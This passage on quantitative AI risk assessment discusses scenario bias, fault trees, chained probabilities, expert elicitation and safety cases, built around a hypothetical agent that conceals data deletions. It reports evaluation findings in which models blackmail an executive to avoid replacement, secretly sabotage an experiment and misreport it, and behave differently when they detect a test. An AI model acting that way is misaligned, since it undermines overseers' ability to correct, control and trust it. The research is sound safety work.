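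*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found that doctors gave a set of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. The study described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them divided 100 per cent among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50 per cent on average. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" received 69 per cent in total, though they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 per cent with the shorter list and 16 per cent with the longer one.

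In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164 per cent. When there were only two outcomes, living or dying in hospital, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99 per cent. People therefore seem to overrate an outcome when the question leaves the alternatives vague, rather than overrating every outcome they are asked about.

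In later experiments, splitting did not always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful girl who loves stuffed animals hates some types of pets. The average answer was 56.2 per cent when the question named no examples. Naming a likely example, such as tarantulas, made no clear difference. Naming an unlikely one, such as horses, lowered the average to 44.6 per cent, even though the question still covered every other type of pet. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, also report that splitting raised estimates in some experiments and lowered them in others.

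The wording of a list affects people's estimates but doesn't always raise them. A developer that lists mostly far-fetched dangers could make the failure seem less likely than if it had listed none.

### Dangers that nobody has described

In the Stanford experiment, the doctors with the short list also made the opposite error, giving too little weight to diseases that nobody had named, just as people did with the pruned fault tree. Leaving possibilities unnamed can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. 20 per cent of the students recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 per cent when it also named several more serious conditions.

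A developer therefore can't avoid bias by refusing to write stories about failure, because its plan for a safe release is also a story, in which the agent passes its tests, the customer sets the right permissions, and monitoring catches any mistake. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

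### What a 96 per cent blackmail rate measures

AI researchers also write detailed stories and test how models act in them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, the model manages email for a fictional firm. It learns that an executive, Kyle, will replace it that afternoon with a model that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

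The researchers had repeatedly revised the story to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, one of them, mentioned "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post reproduced in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* They also tried to remove alternatives to misbehaving. In the final version, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him.

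The 96 per cent is a conditional probability. It estimates how often a model attempts blackmail once it is in this situation, based on the share of runs in a single scenario. The Jerusalem Post later misreported it as misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", which would mean that nearly every situation led to misconduct.

Estimating how often this situation would lead to blackmail in ordinary use requires multiplying the 96 per cent by how often the situation occurs. If it came up in one email session in a million, and the model behaved as it did in the test, there would be just under one case of blackmail per million sessions. Anthropic measured only how often the model chose blackmail once the situation had occurred. Tversky and Kahneman suggest why readers might confuse that rate with the overall one. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has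 occurred than how likely both are to happen, and the higher figure then influences their estimate of the lower one.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. This is good evidence that those pressures caused the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use, since 100 runs of one model without blackmail are still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the details of the story. With the threat but no conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4's rate fell only to 86 per cent, while GPT-4.1's fell from 80 per cent to zero.

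The artificial setting could have lowered the rate as well as raised it. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. But a model's stated reasoning may not show what it believed about the situation, so these figures can't be used to correct the original rate.

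Critics have objected to how artificial the tests are. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called one of them "particularly contrived", and Anthropic itself called it "extremely contrived". In that test, an executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call for help. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* describes a separate disagreement about blackmail. The blogger nostalgebraist seems to think it could be the right choice in a sufficiently extreme scenario, while Hubinger replies that Anthropic wouldn't want Claude to do it even then.

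*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the behaviour must be real because it appeared so consistently in models from different companies. The essay exaggerates that consistency by putting every model above 80 per cent, when only five of the 16 were and four were at 15 per cent or lower. Its main point still holds if the aim is to show that safety training has left a gap, because a few clear cases are enough for that, even in an unrealistic setting. Estimating how often the failure will occur also requires knowing how often the situation arises. Anthropic made no such estimate, but said that its exact scenarios were unlikely to happen and that it knew of no real cases.

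### The 2026 follow-up

By the following summer there was a related real case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The paper then describes new simulated failures the researchers found by searching with Petri.

One of them resembles the coding agent's concealed deletion. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a research agent at an AI laboratory and objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. In one run, it secretly overwrote a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert,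 in one run.

With 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's rate is about 34 to 74 per cent, and a model that showed no covert sabotage in those runs could still have a rate of up to 14 per cent. These ranges account only for chance within this one scenario. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted it mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a model's low rate may mean only that they didn't find the version that would make it misbehave. In a scenario about leaking confidential safety results, Opus 4.5 leaked more often in early versions, where a human go-between was more active, but never in 20 runs of the final version. Lynch and colleagues recommend fixed scenarios that all developers share and that favour no company's models.

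Comparing two versions of a story can reveal more than the rate in either one. Lynch and colleagues also asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74.4 per cent of cases when the prompt said that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models not to refuse, and 3.3 per cent when it said that the opposite label would be used to discourage compliance. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the stated consequence. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so neither rate applies to labelling in general, but the comparison gives developers a specific cause to look for in their own systems.

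A low failure rate in a well-known story is limited evidence too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that agentic misalignment was one of several problems Anthropic found when it began assessing models during training. Anthropic later reported much better results on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on one of them was zero, but it rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

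### A procedure for the coding agent

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way to set a probability. The coding agent's developer can keep these uses apart by following six steps:

1. Fix the event and record an estimate before anyone tells a story.
2. Write the story and pick out the steps that someone can check.
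3. Test those steps.
4. Describe the ways to avoid the failure in equal detail.
5. Keep a catch-all, and make the whole list add up to 100 per cent.
6. Have a second group make an estimate without the story, and compare.

The event is at least one concealed deletion of forbidden production data in the year's 120 million runs. Reviewers imagine 100 companies, each releasing an agent with the same test record, and write down how many would have such a deletion within a year. Suppose they settle on 20. The heart-attack experiment supports asking for a count instead of a percentage, which made inconsistent answers less common. Writing the figure down before hearing the story is only sensible practice. It shows whether reviewers change the figure after they hear the story, but it doesn't make the figure accurate.

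In the story about the retailer, the sale adds drama but gives the developer nothing to test. It is more useful to ask how often the agent works on a nearly full disk and whether it has permission to delete live data there, which the developer can answer from logs and permission settings. It is also useful to ask whether the agent recognises a renamed copy as forbidden and whether it reports a deletion, but the developer needs experiments to find out.

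Suppose the developer finds in the logs that 2,000 runs a month happen on nearly full disks, and recreates the situation in 300 test runs. If the agent leaves the data alone every time, the developer can rule out a deletion rate above about 1 per cent in such runs. A 1 per cent rate would still mean 20 deletions a month, so the estimate should not fall by much. If the agent deletes the data in six test runs and reports it each time, the estimate should rise, because half of the feared failure has now happened. In both cases the estimate changes because of a test result. Finding and testing such steps is ordinary engineering and doesn't depend on the psychology experiments.

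The reviewers also need an equally detailed account of how the year could pass without a concealed deletion. For example, a customer's monitoring might free up space before the agent starts, the database might refuse the command, or the agent might ask for permission. The agent might also delete the data and report it, which would be a serious failure but not the one being estimated. Tversky and Koehler found that splitting the alternative into parts lowers the judged probability of the main event, so this should offset some of the story's effect. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities in similar detail, but they did not test whether this makes estimates more accurate. The examples should be likely ones, because Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that unlikely examples can make the whole category seem less probable.

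In the fifth step, reviewers sort the 100 imaginary companies by how each one's first concealed deletion of the year happens. They count only the first so that a company with two kinds of deletion doesn't appear twice. The second column shows what might happen if reviewers changed one entry because of the story and didn't adjust the others.

| First concealed deletion of the year | Before the story | After the story, unadjusted |
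|---|---|---|
| Clean-up script | 6 | 6 |
| Dropped table | 4 | 4 |
| Live database mistaken for a test copy | 3 | 3 |
| Nearly full disk | 2 | 10 |
| Any other route | 5 | 5 |
| No concealed deletion | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 108 |

Because the total is 108, the reviewers have to decide which other entries to lower, and why. This prevents totals like the physicians' 164 per cent, but it doesn't ensure that the catch-all is large enough. The Stanford doctors knew that their figures had to add up to 100 per cent, and they still gave too little to "none of the above". The developer could check its catch-all against old incident records by counting how many past failures had causes that nobody had listed beforehand.

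The last step uses the same design as the Istanbul experiment. The developer randomly assigns reviewers to two groups and gives both the same definition of the event and the same test results, but only one group reads the story. Suppose the group with the story expects 33 companies to have a concealed deletion, and the other group expects 20. The experiments show that such a comparison can detect a story's effect, but it can't establish which group is closer to the truth. If each group has only a few reviewers, the gap could be due to chance.

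If the gap is too large to be chance, the developer can tell the second group in one plain sentence that the agent sometimes works on nearly full disks. If the group's estimate then rises to 33, the reviewers had probably overlooked that route, as the forecasters may have overlooked Poland. If it stays near 20, the extra 13 probably came from how the story was told. The developer should then use the lower figure and keep the story for designing tests.

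## Breaking a failure into steps and asking experts

The story of the retailer's full disk has several steps that an analyst can check separately. The analyst can then estimate the probability of the whole story by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the estimates. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s, and several research groups have recently adapted it to AI.

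### A chain of conditional probabilities

Suppose the coding agent's developer writes down one series of steps that could lead to a concealed deletion. In this version of the example, one in five customer runs has access to production data.

| Step | Probability, once all the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The run has access to production data | 0.2 |
| The task invites deletion, for example by asking for more disk space | 0.01 |
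| The agent misreads the instruction to leave the data alone, and tries to delete it | 0.01 |
| The safeguard that should block the command fails | 0.05 |
| The agent's report leaves the deletion out | 0.1 |

The product is 1 in 10 million. With 10 million runs a month, that means one concealed deletion a month, twelve times the tolerated rate.

The multiplication is exact if every probability is *conditional* on the steps before it. For three events A, B and C,

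P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 0.05 therefore has to be the safeguard's failure rate when a confused agent is trying to delete production data, which could be quite different from its failure rate across all commands.

As with splitting methods, the developer can measure each step far more easily than the whole failure. Seeing ten concealed deletions in ordinary testing would take about 100 million runs. The developer can instead get the first two probabilities from its logs and set up tests for the other three steps. About 1,000 tempting tasks should produce ten misread instructions, 200 forbidden commands should produce ten safeguard failures, and 100 completed deletions should produce ten incomplete reports. With so few events at each step, the product of the five probabilities could still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

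### When two steps share a cause

Suppose the safeguard asks for approval only when a database has the label "live", and the agent's report lists only changes to databases with that label. A missing label could then lead the agent to misread its instructions, let the command through and keep the deletion out of the report. If this happens often enough, the last two probabilities might both be 0.5 in the runs that get that far. The product becomes

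0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 in a million

That is 50 concealed deletions a month, fifty times the first estimate. The safeguard would still fail 5 per cent of the time in tests on correctly labelled databases.

Even an uncommon shared cause can matter. If missing labels caused only one misreading in 100, but always made both the safeguard and the report fail, the chance that both fail would rise from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent, and the estimate would triple.

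*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests representing a shared cause as a separate event that affects several steps. The coding agent's developer would estimate how often labels are missing, calculate the probability of the whole chain once with labels and once without, and average the two results, weighted by how often each case occurs. This works only for shared causes that somebody has thought of.

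### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him about an even chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent. By the following March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prices on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied 74 per cent.

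Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. They estimate the late stages from what they believe now, although anyone who had watched Trump get through four of the stages in Silver's forecast would have changed their mind about him. They also avoid high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident. Six stages at 0.8 each give 26 per cent, about 17 times as much as six at 0.5. They also forget that there may be a way around a stage. In an example from Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.

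A developer who wanted a low estimate could add a sixth step to the coding agent's chain, such as "no colleague notices in time", and give it a probability of 0.5. That would halve the estimate, even though the failure as the developer defined it doesn't require that step.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages. One of his examples of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied as jefftk in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he thought the alternative routes to revival were too unlikely to matter. He accepted that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed. But he said businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the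 shares who pass each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

Businesses have data on every stage and soon find out if the total was wrong. The coding agent's chain is partly like this because the developer can measure its steps, whereas Silver and Kaufman had to rely mostly on judgement. The dispute rests on a few examples, and Kaufman asked for more before anyone called the method a fallacy.

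The opposite error is also possible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up many routes to an event, each slightly overestimated, can make the event seem almost certain. If a failure has twenty independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18 per cent. An analyst who is reluctant to go below 5 per cent for any route would put it at 64 per cent.

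### Why uncertain inputs need distributions

The probabilities in the chain are themselves uncertain. Suppose the developer can't tell whether the agent misreads 0.1 or 1.9 per cent of the instructions, or whether the safeguard fails 0.5 or 9.5 per cent of the time, and thinks the two values are equally likely in each case. The averages are still 1 and 5 per cent, and if the two uncertainties are unrelated, the average result is still 1 in 10 million. But there is a one in four chance that both values are low, which would make the failure rate 1 in a billion, well within the tolerated limit. There is also a one in four chance that both are high, which would make the rate 3.6 in 10 million. A developer who had only the average wouldn't know that a few hundred more tests of the safeguard could change its decision.

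If one cause, such as poor labelling, makes both values high or both low, the average changes too. The rate is then either 1 in a billion or 3.6 in 10 million, with an average of 1.8 in 10 million.

Real models have more inputs and wider ranges, so analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each level of risk is.

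### Which average to use

In the last example, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the two possible rates implies 1.8 concealed deletions a month. The geometric mean is 1.9 in 100 million, or about one deletion every five months. The arithmetic mean is the right one for deciding how many deletions to expect, or what odds to accept when betting on whether one will happen. The geometric mean can reasonably summarize what a group of forecasters typically believes, but a developer who used it to budget here would set aside about a tenth of the money needed.

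This choice determined the main estimate in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay written for a prize competition. The essay surveyed 42 people about six steps to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. The steps came from an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith. The typical answers for each step ranged from 57 to 97 per cent, and their product was 18.7 per cent. The essay then combined different people's answers to different steps into many synthetic forecasts. The geometric mean of these forecasts, calculated from odds, was 1.6 per cent. Critics pointed out that their arithmetic mean was 9.65 per cent.

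The critics were right if the question is how likely the catastrophe is. The essay's results gave a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk is above 35 per cent, and that possibility alone adds at least 2.7 per cent to the overall probability. This is already more than the 1.6 per cent, which describes a typical forecast. The essay's main recommendation, to find out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, doesn't depend on either average.

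Both figures are useful only for illustrating averaging. The respondents were volunteers, the author admits that some questions were ambiguous, and every forecast assumes the same six steps. Combining answers from different people also ignores any link between one person's answers. People who are pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about others, and ignoring that link lowers the arithmetic mean, as it did for the misread instructions and the safeguard.

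### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* applies this kind of calculation to a whole system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the method's first large-scale use. That study combined fault trees with *event trees*, which start from a mishap, such as a loss of cooling water, and branch on whether each safety system works or fails.

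A neural network has no separate parts to list, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a capable AI system may also fail in ways nobody designed or foresaw. Their version of the method therefore starts from the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and from the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from the system to possible harms, then backwards from the harms. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

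Assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. This is sensible when the evidence is thin, because a developer may be able to defend "between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million" but no single figure. Bands help less near a limit. The coding agent's tolerated rate of 8.3 per billion falls inside the band from 1 to 10 per billion, so an agent in that band could be above or below the limit. Bands also don't account for shared causes such as the missing labels, which raised the estimate by more than the width of a band, fiftyfold.

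### From benchmark scores to expected losses

The non-profit SaferAI has built more detailed models, which connect an AI system's test scores to the damage that criminals could do with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the expected annual loss in dollars is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

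The researchers break the chance of success into a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They first estimate every quantity for attackers without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. They then ask how each would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability, defined by the hardest task it can solve on a benchmark. The two benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

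For example, an expert might look at a Cybench puzzle and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to get into a small company's network using a model that could solve that puzzle and all the easier ones. Once experts have given estimates for five puzzles of increasing difficulty, the researchers can use a new model's benchmark score to update the risk estimate without asking the experts again. This depends on the benchmark measuring the right ability, and neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which some of the attacks rely on.

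The researchers also have to decide how finely to split each attack. According to Murray and colleagues, narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as getting into the network, can allow for methods that nobody has listed, which a finer model leaves out. Different experts may also picture different methods for the same narrow step, so the combined figures might not describe any coherent attack.

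A model of this kind would normally include a *leak* term, which serves the same purpose as the catch-all in a fault tree. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also ignore some links between quantities, such as the likelihood that more criminals would attempt attacks if attacks succeeded more often. Both choices tend to make the estimated risk too low.

### Choosing and questioning the experts

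For one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lies between these, and their reasons.
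2. The group discusses its differences.
3. Each expert makes a second, private estimate.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates.

Under the protocol, experts state their own confidence because this seems to reduce overconfidence. SaferAI also gave them short calibration exercises to practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussions. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round, and a single model could take a month of part-time work. Most of those approached declined, which is unsurprising given this workload, and the nine who accepted may not be typical.

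To combine the answers, the computer picks one expert at random, draws every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Drawing from one expert at a time preserves the links between a person's answers, which *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* did not preserve. The mean of the totals can depend heavily on a few extreme estimates. For the ransomware model, it was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals.

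The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

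Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, varying from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures how experts respond to disagreement, not how accurate they are, since an expert who knew more than the others would have good reason to stay confident.

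In a separate check, the researchers sent a reviewer twelve probabilities for attacks without AI. They had falsified three of the probabilities and invented reasons to support them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved one reviewer and a kind of attack that people have seen many times.

It is also unclear whether asking experts so many detailed questions works better than asking a single direct one. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter argues that cybersecurity experts would do better if they were given a description of an AI model and asked for the yearly risk. The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* asked for both kinds of estimate. The direct answers averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures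 were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. Multiplying gave lower figures, as Yudkowsky would expect, but nobody knows which are closer to the truth. Asking for both at least reveals a gap that the experts can try to explain.

### Language models as stand-ins

Because experts are scarce, SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions as five invented specialists, one of whom led simulated attacks on companies. Claude's probabilities for the ransomware model were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts' and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

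The five simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the prompt said that it could do everything the weaker one could. For two of the nine attacks, they also estimated that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the risk, partly because they reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers traced the rest of the estimated drop to ranges that were too narrow and left out the most damaging outcomes.

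SaferAI relied on these simulated experts for most of its results and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Jackson and colleagues also worry that a language model would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself. A more capable model might recognise what its answers were for and slant them. For now, models are most useful for drafting estimates and reasons for people to challenge. Even close agreement with human experts would not show that a model is accurate, because nobody has checked the experts' estimates against real outcomes.

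### Two ways to build a risk model

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts that compared SaferAI's approach with a leading alternative. The paper's main authors include developers of both approaches, so they know the methods well but aren't neutral.

SaferAI starts from particular attacks and estimates the damage. Earlier in 2026, Jackson and others proposed an alternative that starts from a decision, such as whether to pause a release, and estimates the probability that the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks has crossed a set threshold. Their method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The diagram also includes defences, so users can see how much a stronger defence would help. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks too, but builds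 each one around a single attack.

A network can represent shared causes explicitly, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

The workshop found weaknesses that affect both approaches. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The coding agent's five steps form ten pairs that might be linked, and ten steps would form 45. Models that cover only selected scenarios may also give only a lower bound on the total risk, which can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve but can't show that a system is safe enough.

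Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different totals but all rank the same safeguard as the most useful, that ranking is probably sound. Agreement on the total is less reassuring if every model omits the same route to failure. For the coding agent, three chains that all ignored missing labels could give similar totals that are all fifty times too low.

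There have been no AI catastrophes, so none of these models has a record of predicting them correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example with trials that measure how much an AI helps novice hackers with one step of an attack.

### Forecasting skill and events without precedent

Superforecasters have good records on questions that get settled, usually within a few years. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a study in which superforecasters and AI experts agreed on many numerical predictions about AI but still disagreed about existential risk after discussing it. Where the two groups make the same predictions, later results can't show which is right about the risk. Specialists also disagree among themselves. When reviewers gave probabilities for Carlsmith's steps, the median result was about 9 per cent, but a curve fitted to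 their answers put one expert in ten above 17 per cent and one in twenty above 27 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI's abilities would help with one step of a cyberattack. Many individual steps resemble ordinary forecasting questions, which is some reason for optimism. The coding agent's developer could ask its experts to predict how many of 200 forbidden commands the safeguard will block, run the test, and give more weight to those who came closest. Good predictions would be a reason to trust the same experts' estimates for a similar, untested safeguard. They would be little evidence of whether those experts could spot a missing label, or any other route that the chain leaves out.

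## Putting the estimates into a safety case

Suppose the coding agent's developer has estimated by importance sampling that the agent makes 2 concealed deletions per 10 million runs. The safety case needs that number and a second one for the developer's confidence that the argument behind the estimate is sound. People easily confuse the two because the estimate has its own 95 per cent interval, from about 1.6 to 2.4 per 10 million. That interval accounts only for chance in which runs the developer sampled. If the test tasks don't resemble customers' tasks, the true rate could be far outside it.

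### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the developer has a 5 per cent doubt that its test inputs resemble real use, and thinks the agent would make a concealed deletion in 1 run in 10,000 if they don't. The rule gives

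(0.0000002 × 0.95) + (0.0001 × 0.05) = 0.0000052

That is about 5 in a million, or 52 deletions a month instead of two. The doubt accounts for 50 of the 52. The agent's test record can't rule out a rate this high, because even 20,000 fully realistic runs without a failure rule out only rates above 1.5 in 10,000.

The developer should therefore focus on the doubt. Halving the original estimate would remove only one deletion a month from the total, while halving the doubt would remove 25. A database that refused nine in ten forbidden commands would cut the total to about five, provided it worked equally well whether or not the tests were realistic. More argument alone won't bring the total down to the tolerated rate. Even if the original estimate were zero, the doubt would have to fall below about 1 in 12,000, and nobody could justify that much confidence about what customers will ask an agent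 to do.

The figure of 52 is also an average of two different situations. There is a 95 per cent chance of about two deletions a month and a 5 per cent chance of about a thousand, and a small release could show which is true. At the higher rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one deletion in 40,000 customer runs, which the developer could find in the database logs. If there were none, the probability of the higher rate would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the expected total to about three a month. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar approach to aircraft. People initially need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and the experience they gain then supports longer use.

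The rule's weak point is the failure rate it assumes if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part to estimate. If the agent's rate were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the total would be 2.4 deletions a month, and doubt about the argument would hardly affect it. A developer should therefore show how the total changes over a range of these rates.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. In their example, a report's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million.

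They also describe a real decision that relied on a flawed argument. Physicists had put the chance that an American particle collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people can only observe a planet that has survived. The corrected risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument and that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true.

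### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to find where it might fail. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric.

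For the coding agent, the theory is that weighted runs from an altered copy reveal the real agent's failure rate. The model includes the mix of customers' tasks and the routes by which the altered copy fails. The calculations include the code that computes the weights. A second team rerunning that code might find a programming error, but would not discover that customers rename their databases. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people replicate the calculations and also try to reach the same probability from different theories and models.

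### Assurance 2.0 step by step

The 5 per cent in the example combines many separate doubts. Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems such as flight controls and reactors, requires people to write down these doubts and deal with them one at a time.

The developer might start with a strong claim, such as "The agent never makes a concealed deletion", but few people would have much confidence in it. It could instead claim that the agent makes a concealed deletion less than once in 120 million runs. This claim states a probability, and how confident people should be that the claim is true is a separate question. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this form when the aim is to argue for a particular probability.

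The developer then breaks the main claim into parts, such as that the agent seldom tries to delete forbidden data, that the database blocks most attempts, and that reports reveal most of the rest. These parts support the main claim only under certain conditions, which Assurance 2.0 calls *side-claims*. One is that the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. The parts and side-claims together must guarantee the main claim. If they only suggest it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the reasoning is wrong or something is missing.

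The developer adds evidence to the safety case in two stages. It first states what it measured, such as "The database blocked 190 of 200 forbidden commands." It then uses that result to argue for a more useful claim, such as "The database blocks about 95 per cent of the forbidden commands that customers' agents issue." The second claim needs another side-claim, that the 200 commands resemble those in real use.

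Reviewers also ask how much the evidence adds, because a developer's high confidence can mostly predate the tests. In the earlier example of a hidden tendency, a clean result from weak tests raised the developer's confidence only from 90 to about 93 per cent.

Reviewers then look for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types:

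- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a customer's log in which the database carried out a forbidden command.
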